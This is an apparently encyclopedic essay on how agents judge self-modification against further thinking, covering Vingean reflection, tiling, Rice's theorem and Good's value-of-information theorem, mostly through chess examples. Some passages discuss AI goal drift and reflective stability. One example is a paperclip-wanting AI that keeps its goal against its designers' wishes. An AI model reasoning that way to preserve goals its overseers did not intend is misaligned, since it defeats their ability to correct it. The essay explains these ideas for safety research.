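# Self-Modification and Further Thinking in Agents That Cannot Predict Their Own Thoughts

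## The choice between changing one's code, thinking longer and acting

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that picks actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a chess program that chooses moves to win. Most theories of rational choice take the agent's way of thinking as given and address only what it should do. The agents discussed here can also examine their own thinking and decide whether to continue it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) gives a small example in *Vingean reflection*. A chess player with a model of itself would move at once, rather than think for another minute, if it expected that minute's thoughts to aim at losing the game. So before it continues, it needs some idea of what its further thinking will aim at. It cannot get this by listing the thoughts in advance, because listing them would mean having them, which would use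 up the minute.

At any point in the game, such a player has three options. It can play the move that looks best now. It can think further, which means running its present code for longer before playing. Or it can self-modify, which means changing its code (how it searches, how it scores positions, even what it is trying to achieve) and letting the changed program pick the move.

To compare these, the player needs a common scale. A utility function provides one by giving each outcome a number, say 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected utility of a move is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities, so a move that wins half the time and draws three times in ten is worth 0.65. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in every situation, and "Answer the king's pawn with the French Defence" could be one small part of a chess player's policy.

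For the choice between acting and thinking there is a well-developed theory, and Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, gives a current version of it. Write H for the record of everything the agent has computed so far, and R(H) for the loss it expects if it stops and takes the best action it can see. One more computation c has a cost, and it leads to a longer record H′, from which the agent carries on as well as it can, with a total expected loss and cost of V(H′). The rule is to stop when

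R(H) ≤ cost of c + expected value of V(H′), for every available computation c.

The definition of V includes the assumption that whoever holds the longer record will choose the best action by the same measure of loss that the agent uses now. A computation in this model can change what the agent believes and which further computations are open to it, but not the loss function or the rule for choosing at the end. The model therefore excludes changing the code. It also takes for granted that the chess player's further thoughts will aim at winning, which is what the player was worried about.

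### Keeping the present code is also a choice

In formal models of self-modification, keeping the present code is a choice, so it needs a defence even when nobody has proposed a change. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), the agent's current action can change how it chooses later ones. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) represents every action as a pair consisting of something the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose its next action. An agent that modifies nothing must still select a next policy, and it selects the one it already has. The standard textbook agent, which cannot change itself, is the special case in which only one policy is available.

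(Both models let the agent make any change to itself at any time, which overstates what a real system could do. The exaggeration is deliberate, because the aim was to cover the worst case.)

Once the second slot exists, the player must assign a value to whatever could fill it, including its present policy. Suppose the player has noticed that it handles endgames badly. To decide whether to keep its code, it must estimate how that code will play endgames it has not reached yet, just as it would for a replacement. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks why an agent without some notion of trust in its own reasoning should believe that its own continued existence is valuable. A player that cares only about winning has no reason to keep running its current code unless it has grounds for believing that this code tends to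 win.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain why the standard theories missed this. Alexei plays a video game from outside, through a screen and a controller. Nothing in the game can alter his brain, so he can treat himself as an unchanging atom. Emmy is part of the world she acts on and is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, so her actions also affect her own future thinking. Demski and Garrabrant argue that for an agent in Emmy's position, the future self is just another part of the environment.

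For this reason, the word *successor* covers both the agent that exists after a modification and the agent that exists after more thinking. The chess program at 10:01, after another minute of search, is the successor of the program at 10:00. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) divides an agent in the same way, into "agent-moments", one for each decision. An earlier agent-moment trusts a later one if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the later one.

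### How thinking longer differs from rewriting

Changing one's code and thinking longer both leave the decision to a successor, as people constantly do. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans the driving route to a new city but not each step, and trusts their later self to work out the rest.

In both cases, the present agent may also have the successor's full program in front of it and still not know which move that program will choose. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe a box with one chute where a ball goes in, two where it can come out, and a Rube Goldberg machine in between. A reasoner may know exactly which machine is in the box but not know where the ball will come out. This uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty (Demski and colleagues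 prefer "computational uncertainty"). Standard probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Chess players face it all the time, since they know the rules and can see the position but may not know whether there is a forced mate in twelve.

An agent can generally take back a thought more easily than a rewrite of its code. It can keep a copy of its old program, but the successor decides whether to load it. If the rewrite damaged the part of the program that would notice the damage, the old copy goes unused. Further thinking normally leaves the code and its checks in place. After thinking for another minute, a chess-playing agent can find the new line unconvincing and play the move it first had in mind. It has still used up the minute, and an agent that has followed an argument to its conclusion cannot easily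 return to its state before seeing it.

Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will not have observed all the consequences at any finite time. A minute of thinking is temporary, so the player can make its move, see how the game goes, and gain a little evidence about whether thinking for longer helps in similar positions.

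In theory, further thinking alters only beliefs, while self-modification can alter everything, including goals. The 2016 paper on self-modification models changes of policy and changes of utility function separately, and certain pitfalls appear only in the second model. The distinction between further thinking and self-modification is much less clear in outward behaviour. Demski and colleagues imagine one robot that alters its own circuits with a soldering iron, and another that only pretends to solder and then acts, in the situations concerned, as the altered robot would have acted. An observer could not tell the two apart. So a program can come to behave very differently without any change to its code, if the code already allowed for the new behaviour. Running longer also changes a system that learns as it runs. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly treat learning over time, improving oneself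 and building a separate new agent as versions of a single problem of delegation.

The remaining consideration is what the agent knows about the result. Unlike its present code, a program the agent has just written has no track record. The agent does choose the new program, so it could pick one simple enough to predict completely, such as one that replays a memorised opening. But it would hardly want to, because the point of a rewrite is usually to play better, and an agent cannot in general work out the exact moves of a better player in advance (Vinge's principle).

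### Error, standpoint and values

Divergence occurs when a successor's thoughts depart from what the agent that handed over to it would endorse. It can happen without outside interference, through either further thinking or a rewrite of the agent's code. It has three forms, which are worth distinguishing because they can all lead to the same lost game.

Even if the later player still aims to win, thinking longer may lead it to choose a worse move. Suppose a chess program scores positions by counting pieces, and another minute lets it search seven single moves ahead instead of six. The seventh is its own queen taking a pawn, so the program counts itself a pawn up and switches to that line. It has not searched the eighth, in which a rook takes the queen.

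A changed standpoint is harder to spot, because every step of the later reasoning may be correct. Suppose the opponent has read the player's code and can choose between a sharp opening and a quiet one. If the code meets the sharp opening with a risky counterattack, the opponent tries it in one game out of ten. If the code meets it with patient defence, the opponent tries it in nine out of ten. The numbers here are invented, but let the player win 60% of quiet games, 40% of sharp games in which it defends, and 30% of sharp games in which it counterattacks. Before the game, the counterattacking policy is clearly better:

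- counterattack: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 60% = 57% of games won
- defend: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 42% of games won

Then the sharp opening turns up anyway. A player that thinks afresh from the position on the board correctly finds that defending wins 40% of the time and counterattacking 30%, so it defends. It still wants to win, but it is choosing for this one game, whereas the earlier player was choosing for all the games it might find itself in. An opponent that can read the code will predict the switch, which brings back the 42%. Demski and colleagues give nuclear deterrence as an example of the same structure. The promise to retaliate prevents the attack, but an agent that decides afresh after an attack finds retaliation harmful and holds back. Decision theorists disagree about which of the two standpoints a rational agent should take.

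Finally, the later player may no longer want to win. A long analysis might leave it preferring beautiful games to won ones, or a rewrite meant to encourage attacking play might make attacking its goal instead of winning. Such a successor could calculate flawlessly and still win less often, so a player that now wants to win has a reason to avoid it. The extreme case is Yudkowsky's player, which would try to lose if it thought further.

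Rechecking the calculation is a decent remedy for error, but it doesn't help with a changed standpoint, because there is no mistake to find. If the agent's values have changed, rechecking may even make things worse when the successor runs the check and judges the result by its new goal.

### Where the question came from

Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea that a machine might improve its own design to the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which gave artificial intelligence its name. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the British statistician Irving John Good wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, Good argued that because designing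 machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design better machines than humans can. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

Good worked on the theory of when to stop thinking as well as on building a better thinker. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), he proposed in 1968 to guide a chess program's search by how much each further computation could be expected to improve the final choice. He later used the name "Type II rationality" for an agent that chooses its computations optimally before it acts. But the line of research from the chess proposal to Tuisov evaluates computations for an agent whose goal and decision rule stay fixed, and it hardly addresses an agent that might rewrite either.

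The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the agent's judgement of its own successors a research topic in the 2014 agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. They expected that people might build a generally intelligent system that went on to improve itself, rather than specify a superintelligent one directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about its own modifications. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a longer treatment by the same two researchers, added that the usual framework, expected utility maximisation, fails to capture this reasoning because it has no place for an agent that must judge a smarter successor in abstract terms. Yudkowsky's entry, last edited in June 2016, widened the question to the form it has here, which also covers an agent that never rewrites its code but considers the consequences of keeping it or of thinking for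 another minute.

Christiano doubts that self-modification is a separate problem. An agent A that estimates any quantity as well as humans do can also estimate how good an outcome is when it contains another agent B, which might be a new design or A itself after further observations. A's estimate will not be predictably too high or too low, so A will give B's existence the right weight. On this view, self-modification is a special case of deciding under logical uncertainty, and any agent that reasons at a human level will cope with it.

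Soares and Fallenstein grant that an agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would also reason well about building successors. They single out this case because human reasoning is fallible and this path is critically important. The remaining dispute is over how much the "if" assumes. Christiano stipulates that A is a good estimator, but the chess player is not guaranteed to be one. The same program produces both its later thoughts and its estimate of how well they will go, so a flaw in the thinking may well be a flaw in the estimate too.

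## How an agent can judge thoughts it cannot predict

A chess player cannot check its future moves in advance if it will think any better later than it does now. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, met the same difficulty when he tried to write about a mind greater than a human's. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge's account of the editor John Campbell rejecting the attempt: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to think such a character's thoughts before writing them down.

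### Why a weaker player cannot predict a stronger one

The general form of this difficulty is Vinge's principle. In the version given by Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain complicated enough to rule out perfect play. For two chess players, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that in every position the weaker player can work out, in the time available at the board, which move the stronger player would make.
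2. The weaker player is free to make the same move.
3. Two players who make the same move in every position play equally well.
4. So the weaker player can play as well as the stronger one, which contradicts the description of the two.

The supposition in the first line must be false. This conclusion is fairly modest, because the weaker player may still predict many of the stronger player's moves. If there is only one way to recapture a queen, a beginner and a champion will both find it. But the weaker player must fail to predict at least some of the moves where the stronger player chooses better, or it could copy those moves and play equally well.

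The principle concerns skill in choosing, so it also matters whether the predictor is free to make the same move. Anyone can predict that a champion weightlifter will lift the bar, but the prediction doesn't help them lift it.

The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its programmers had the complete code, but they could not work through its consequences during a game. If they could have predicted its move in every position, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves, so making the program superhuman meant giving up the ability to foresee its moves.

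A reader's comment under Arbital's entry objects that the programmers could have computed Deep Blue's moves by hand, on paper. They could have in principle, but Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions a second in that match, so a person who took one second per position would need over three years to reproduce one second of its search. The principle compares agents with particular resources, in this case a person working in their head within the time limits of a chess game. The same reader doubts whether a program that is merely faster should be called more intelligent. The argument requires only that the program make better moves in the time allowed, whether or not we call it more intelligent.

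The argument fails in tic-tac-toe because neither player needs to be the weaker one. An attentive child can learn to force a draw against anyone. As *What is Vinge’s principle?* points out, there is a limit to how well anybody can play the game, even a superintelligent opponent. You might still fail to guess its first move, since all nine opening squares lead to a draw with correct play, but you would lose nothing by guessing wrong. The same entry calls a domain *rich*, relative to a given level of intelligence, if perfect decisions are beyond that level. Chess is rich for people but would not be rich for a machine large enough to search the whole game.

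Few domains outside board games have a ceiling of this kind. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a real chess game that chess manuals don't cover, such as bribing the opponent with candy or switching the pieces while the opponent looks away. Most of these would also work in tic-tac-toe, so an agent can rely on the tic-tac-toe exception only if it knows that its successor can do nothing except fill in squares.

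The two players can also be the same agent at different times. The weaker player is the chess program at 10:00, and the stronger one is its successor at 10:01, with the same code but more positions examined. If the program at 10:00 could predict its 10:01 move, it could play that move at once and save the minute. It could run an exact copy of itself to find the move, but on the same hardware the copy would also need a minute.

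This holds only to the extent that the extra minute improves the play. A program that has already found a forced mate can predict its move at 10:01 quite well, and the extra minute would not improve that move.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would choose them in order to win. Arbital calls it *Vingean uncertainty* when someone considering a sufficiently intelligent program becomes less confident of its exact actions but more confident of their outcome.

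Suppose a club player guesses a weak program's next move six times in ten and wins half of their games. The programmers then let the program search much deeper, and now the club player guesses right four times in ten and almost never wins. Both changes happen because the program has replaced some of the moves the club player would have made with better ones.

A forecast of a game's result doesn't follow from forecasts of its individual moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. On every turn, RandomBlue picks a move at random, using the probabilities that you would assign to Deep Blue's possible moves. You therefore have the same expectations about either program's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue, while you have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

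A simplified game shows where the difference comes from. Suppose every position offers two plausible moves, one sound and one losing, and you can't tell which is which. You give each move a 50% chance of being played, and over many turns this forecast is well calibrated for both programs. RandomBlue's chance of picking the sound move forty times in a row is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Deep Blue can tell the moves apart, so it picks the sound one all forty times. Your 50% came from your ignorance, which Deep Blue doesn't share. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would know which move was sound and put 100% on it every time, so a RandomBlue built from its forecasts would play just like Deep Blue.

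Surprising moves also mean different things in the two cases. Let EU[m] be Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move m. Deep Blue plays z only if EU[z] > EU[y] for every other move y. If you expected x and it plays z, you learn that EU[z] > EU[x]. Most likely z is better than you realised, and you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a bad move chosen at random, so you should expect to beat it sooner.

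The chess player can apply this to its own next minute of thought. If it changes its mind in that time, it will probably have found a better move. But this inference assumes that the search aims at winning and is good at it. If a player's further thinking aimed at losing, a surprising move would probably be an unexpectedly good way to lose. And even a program that aims at winning may change its mind for the worse if it stops its search one move too early.

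Justifying that assumption requires understanding how the search works. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton. Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. He lacked the idea, which Claude Shannon described in 1950, that a machine can follow a tree of moves and replies, then work back from the results to choose a move. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be quite difficult to justify confidence in any chess program without that idea. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but knowing that it searched such a tree gave them a reason to expect a good one.

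### Approving a successor without listing its actions

Yudkowsky defines Vingean reflection as reasoning about cognitive systems whose exact future outputs one cannot predict, especially oneself and systems very similar to oneself. The reasoner must still predict what will happen if the system runs in its environment. According to Arbital, an agent that approves a successor's design must do so without knowing exactly what the successor will sense, what internal state it will be in or what it will do.

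The constraint rules out backward induction, a standard way to evaluate a plan that contains later decisions. In backward induction, the agent starts from the last decision, works out what it will choose there, replaces the decision with the value of that choice, and repeats this for each earlier decision until it reaches the present. To judge a chess successor this way, the parent agent needs to know the successor's move in every position that might come up. If the opponent has thirty possible replies each time, the game can reach the successor's tenth move in about 20 trillion (30^9) ways. A bigger computer wouldn't remove the difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the parent could work out all those moves, the successor would not be smarter than the parent.

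Research on tiling, meaning designs that approve successors like themselves, uses a different rule: mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers. These are the logical phrases "for every" and "there is". Compare two statements that a parent might try to establish:

- In this position the successor will move its knight to f3, in that one it will take the pawn (and so on through all the positions), and each of these moves serves the goal.
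- For every move m, if the successor plays m, it will have found that m serves the goal.

The parent can establish the "for every" statement without knowing any of the successor's moves. Suppose the successor has a huge search routine that proposes moves and a short final routine that sends a move to the board only after checking it. If nothing can reach the board except through the final routine, the parent needs to read only that routine and the barrier that prevents anything from bypassing it, no matter how the search routine finds moves.

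But the parent wants to know that the moves will be good, which takes a longer argument:

1. For every move m, if the successor plays m, it has found that m serves the goal.
2. For every move m, if the successor finds that m serves the goal, then m does serve the goal.
3. Therefore every move that the successor plays serves the goal.

The parent can support the first line by reading the code. The second is much harder to justify because it requires trusting the successor's findings. If the successor reasons as the parent does, the parent has to show that its own way of reasoning is trustworthy, and a consistent agent that relies on proofs cannot simply do so (the Löbian obstacle). "The goal" must also mean the parent's goal throughout, or a successor with changed values would pass. The parent also has to show separately that its successor will act, because a program that never moves satisfies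 all three lines but loses on time.

How much an agent can establish with such arguments depends on the task. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general that has to run an entire war. Present verification techniques could ensure that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement. A property such as "it checks every target against the list before it fires" may depend on a fairly small piece of code, unlike "every order the general gives helps to win the war." The general is needed to come up with strategies nobody has listed.

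### The objection from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory by the American logician Henry Gordon Rice, seems to rule out even this more modest inspection. It concerns behavioural properties, which depend only on what a program does, not on its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

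"Plays sound chess" is a property of this kind. For any program P, we can build another that runs P and then plays as some known sound program would. The combined program plays sound chess if P finishes, and never makes a move if P runs forever. A procedure that could judge every chess program could therefore determine which programs finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

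In the online discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source*, the questioner concludes that an agent cannot reliably determine which decision theory it uses, even by reading its own source code. A reply points out that the theorem rules out only an algorithm that works for all programs, so people can still prove things about particular ones, such as that a program consisting of "return 0" halts.

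The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge gave a similar answer to a paper that used computability theory to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* observes that a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, yet we would hardly call humans unpredictable in principle, because the programs they actually follow have some logic to them.

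An agent choosing a successor should therefore approve only designs it understands well enough to judge. It can ignore the program built from P, because it doesn't have to judge every program. It can also choose a design that doesn't depend on whether its search would ever finish, such as one whose final routine stops the search after three minutes and plays the best move that has passed the check so far.

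An agent that follows this rule must reject some good programs, because Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that always reaches a verdict, approves every good program and never approves a bad one. The rule also helps more with new code than with old. An agent can choose a well-organized design for its successor, but it did not choose the design it started with. If its present code is disorganized, it may be able to establish very little about that code, and it still has to decide whether to keep running it.

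Programming languages offer a small working example. Some languages let a running program inspect and change the interpreter that executes it, which long made them hard to reason about formally. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) cites Mitchell Wand's 1998 result that, in one such setting, no two programs are safely interchangeable unless they differ only in variable names. Amin's remedy lets anyone, including a language model, propose a change to the interpreter, but the change takes effect only if it comes with a proof that a small, trusted checker accepts.

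In Amin's demonstration, the proof must show that the change extends the language without altering what it already did. At first the expression (2 3 4) has no meaning, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes a number in the first position multiply whatever follows, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate accepts this change but rejects one that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists. The system can modify the gate too, but only through another gate one level up.

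Amin thus shows that we can prove things about a system that rewrites itself, provided the system accepts only changes of a kind it can check. But leaving old results intact is a much simpler property than playing better chess, and a player that wants to improve needs grounds for believing that a change will make it play better.

### Agents that approve of their own thinking

An agent that examines how it thinks may find that it would rather think differently. Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively stable if it already thinks the way it wants to think. An agent can be stable in one respect and not in another. For example, a chess player that knows it handles endgames badly will want a new endgame routine, but it will want to keep the aim of winning, because a successor with some other aim would probably win less.

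An agent's willingness to keep a feature doesn't make that feature stable. For example, a player might accept any plan with at least an even chance of winning. It would then approve any successor that won at least half its games, whether that successor kept the same relaxed standard or always looked for the best available chance. After a few rewrites the relaxed standard might be gone, even though no version of the player objected to it. A player that looks for the best chance from the start has a reason to reject a successor with the relaxed standard.

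An agent can be stable, in that it has examined itself and found nothing to change, and still have bad goals. Yudkowsky explains why in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he knows that he would then kill people and he doesn't want that to happen. A machine that wants only paperclips would refuse a pill that made it care about people, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Since both approve of their own goals by the same reasoning, their approval isn't evidence of which goals are good.

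An AI will generally have a reason to repair a fault of ability, such as being unable to beat a human at poker or crashing when it sees a picture of a dolphin, whatever its goals are. But if its designers hoped it would care about human flourishing and it wants paperclips instead, it has no reason to change that goal, because by its own measure nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky extends the point to decision theories, since two agents can follow different ones and each approve of its own.

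False beliefs look more hopeful, because evidence corrects most of them. But before an agent can learn from evidence it needs a prior, the set of probabilities it starts from, and it will judge any replacement for these probabilities by using them. Suppose a chess player is 90% sure that its opponent will fall for a certain trap, when the true frequency is 50%. It measures the error of a forecast by the square of its distance from the result (1 if the opponent falls for the trap, 0 if not), and considers rewriting its forecast to 50%. By its own probabilities, the expected errors are:

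- keep 90%: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09
- change to 50%: 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.25

So the player keeps its 90% forecast. At the true frequency, keeping it gives an average error of 0.41, and changing it would have given 0.25. Any other starting forecast would have passed the same test, because the player computes the expected error from the forecast it is testing.

A player that learns in the usual way would lower the 90% after enough games. An agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability is happy for its successors to have the updated beliefs. But the prior also determines what the agent learns from evidence, and more games don't help a player whose prior leads it to expect the opposite of whatever has happened so far. Each time the trap fails, this player becomes more confident that it will work next time. If it then evaluates its way of learning, having been wrong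 in every game will lead it to expect to be right in the next one.

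## What another minute of thinking is worth

Suppose an agent does learn sensibly and has to choose between two plans. Plan A is worth 60 for certain. Plan B is worth 100 if it works and 0 if it fails, and the agent gives each result a 50% chance. If it acts now it takes plan A, since plan B is worth only 50 on average. If it can first analyse plan B perfectly, it will take B when B works and A when B fails:

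0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

So perfect analysis is worth 20 to this agent, not counting the resources it uses. The agent can calculate that value in advance, even though it cannot know what the analysis will conclude.

### Good's theorem

The example is an instance of a theorem that Good published in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should collect more evidence when they could act on the probabilities that their present evidence supports. Good answered that free evidence never lowers expected utility and usually raises it. Others had come close before him. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) draws attention to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, and *The Value of Knowledge* (Skyrms) describes two manuscript pages on the subject that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

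In the proof, P(k) is the probability that the evidence turns out to be k, and U(j, k) is the expected utility of plan j once the agent knows k.

- Deciding now is worth the maximum over plans j of Σ P(k) U(j, k).
- Looking first is worth Σ P(k) × (the maximum over plans j of U(j, k)).

Let j* be the plan the agent would choose now. After looking, it can still choose j*, and it will switch only to a plan it then expects to be better. So for every k, the best plan is worth at least U(j*, k), and averaging over k gives the theorem. The two values are equal only if j* would still be a best plan whatever the agent found out.

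Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this with taxation. If every American state adopted the tax system that maximized its own residents' total income, the national total would be at least as high as under any single national system.

The theorem concerns averages, so people can still be unlucky. A gambler who follows a wrong racing tip, for example, may lose a bet they would not otherwise have made.

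### What the proof takes for granted

Good's argument needs all of the following:

- Looking costs nothing. This excludes costs in time and missed opportunities as well as money, and sometimes the knowledge is itself a cost. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography, and who can first find out for free who the villain is.
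- Looking does not change how well the plans would turn out. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure. Other people may also react to the agent's becoming informed, as London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, point out before they prove a similar theorem about refining one's values.
- The later agent updates its beliefs correctly.
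- The later agent has the same utility function as the present one.
- The later agent acts on what it finds, by choosing the plan that is best according to its new beliefs and that utility function.

The two-plan example shows what happens when one of the last three premises fails. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. With that defect, our agent would take plan A when plan B would work and plan B when it would fail, for an average of 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30. An agent that analysed the plans correctly but had come to want the lowest score would make the same choices and also get 30. So would Skyrms's "compulsive loser", who draws the right conclusion and then picks the worst option. For each of these agents, the analysis is worth −30 instead of 20.

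Skyrms adds that Good's agent must know in advance that it will update and choose well, which a fallible agent may have reason to doubt.

Even a flawless reasoner can end up worse off by looking if it cannot tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance rules out everything except the true position and its two neighbours. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays $1 if the number is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. Without looking you would buy neither, because each has a 50% chance of winning. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand points, a glance leads you to buy the losing bet.

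You could avoid the loss if you knew that your glance had left exactly 52, 53 and 54 open, because only a hand at 53 leaves those three. Ahmed and Salow think you can't learn this much from a glance. They accept that philosophers dispute their description of the evidence, but if the theorem depends on how that dispute is resolved, the theorem is less obvious than it looks.

### Pricing a single computation

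Good's theorem doesn't help an agent choose between computations, or tell when one costs more than it is worth. In 1989 the computer scientists Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, addressed both problems by treating each step of a search as an action with a value of its own:

value of a computation = expected value of the best action after it − expected value of the action now preferred − cost of delay

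In the two-plan example, perfect analysis is worth 80 − 60 = 20, minus what the agent loses by delaying, so it is worth doing if that loss is less than 20. Liu (1999), summarizing Russell and Wefald's book in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, notes that a computation may have no value either because the agent loses more from the delay than it gains, or because no possible result would change what the agent does.

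The agent has to estimate the first term before it knows what the computation will find. Russell and Wefald estimate it from statistics on similar computations. Suppose a chess-playing agent scores moves by their chance of winning, and gives a knight move 60% and a bishop move 55%. In its records, another minute spent on a move of this kind raised the score by 10 points half the time and lowered it by 10 points the other half.

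- If it studies the bishop move, the score becomes 65 or 45. The player switches in the first case and keeps the knight move in the second, for an average of 62.5. The minute is worth 2.5 points before its cost.
- If it studies the knight move, the score becomes 70 or 50. In the second case it switches to the bishop move, which again gives an average of 62.5 and a gain of 2.5.
- If it studies a rook move that now stands at 45%, the score can reach only 55. The player will play the knight move whatever happens, so the minute is worth nothing.

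If the knight move turns out to be worth 70, the player gains nothing from finding out, because it would have played the move anyway. It gains only when the extra thinking changes which move it plays.

The records must also be unbiased, meaning that rises and falls cancel out. As Skyrms puts it, "If you know where you're going, you're already there." If another minute usually added 5 points to moves of this kind, the player should add the 5 points now and skip the extra minute.

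Russell and Wefald tested their approach on the board game Othello, with a program that ran search steps in order of estimated value. It soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, the standard method at the time, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs scored positions the same way, so the difference came from which positions they examined.

To limit computation, the Othello program valued each step as if it were the last one before the move. Russell and Wefald recognised that this assumption does not hold in general. For example, suppose the agent with the two plans can't analyse plan B perfectly but has two rough checks of it. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. After one favourable check, plan B is worth 60, the same as plan A, so a single check is worth nothing. After two favourable checks, plan B has a 69% chance of working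 and is worth about 69. The agent gets two favourable results 26% of the time, so together the checks are worth about 0.26 × 9.2 = 2.4. If each check reduces the agent's total by 1 and the agent skips the second after an unfavourable first, the average reduction is 1.5, which leaves a net gain of 0.9. An agent following the single-step rule would miss this gain because it would not run the first check.

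The fuller definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) avoids this flaw by counting the computations that would follow, as Tuisov's stopping rule does. This makes the value much harder to calculate, because the agent has to consider all the ways its thinking might continue.

Hay and colleagues proved that the single-step rule can make an agent stop thinking too early but never too late. Whenever it calls for another computation, the best possible rule also continues. They also showed that the best rule's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 20 and each computation costs 1, the average is at most 20. On a particular occasion the agent may be right to run more than 20, because favourable and unfavourable results can keep cancelling out and leave it as undecided as it was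 at the start. The computations it has already run are no reason to stop.

### When the evidence is one's own reasoning

So far, we have treated the result of a calculation like an observation. But Good's proof uses ordinary probability theory, which cannot represent logical uncertainty.

Suppose that whether plan B works follows from what the agent already knows, as a forced mate follows from the rules of chess and the position on the board. An agent that satisfied the axioms of probability would then give plan B a chance of either 100% or 0%. It would get 100 in the first case and 60 in the second by acting at once, and analysis could not improve either result. The theorem still holds for this agent, but only because thinking and not thinking are worth the same. Only an agent that gives plan B a 50% chance before the analysis can gain the 20, and that agent violates the axioms the proof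 depends on.

Good knew that probabilities can change through thought alone and called such probabilities "dynamic". Skyrms extended the theorem to them by replacing every assumption about how the change happens with a condition he called M. Under M, if the agent now supposes that it will end up with certain probabilities, it must adopt those probabilities under that supposition. For example, if it supposes that its analysis will leave it 80% sure that plan B works, it must, under that supposition, already give plan B an 80% chance of working.

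So the agent's present probability is the average of the ones it might reach. Let p be its probability that plan B works. The better of the two plans is worth the larger of 60 and 100p. The graph of this value is flat at 60 until p reaches 0.6, then rises in a straight line to 100. Since the graph bends only upwards, the average height of any two points on it is at least the graph's height at their average p. If analysis is equally likely to move p from 0.5 to 0.2 or to 0.8, the agent expects (60 + 80) / 2 = 70 from analysing first, compared with 60 from acting now.

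Skyrms's version therefore covers a minute of pure thought, but it requires more of the agent. Condition M holds automatically when an agent updates in the standard way on an observation. When the agent is only going to think, M amounts to a belief that its thinking will be a way of learning something, and the theorem doesn't justify that belief. It also doesn't explain how an agent should arrive at 50% for an unfinished calculation. Finally, the theorem assumes that looking uses no resources, which is never quite true of thinking because every computation takes machine time.

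### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. If the agent uses up 3 units of value to discover that analysis is worth 20, it should perhaps have first checked whether that estimate was worth 3, which would also have used up some value.

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the simplest description of the problem, the options are sums of money. But the saver can also choose how to deliberate about the sum, so a better description counts methods of deliberation as options too. The saver may then deliberate about which method to use, which adds methods for choosing methods, and so on, because every reason for adding one level is also a reason for adding the next.

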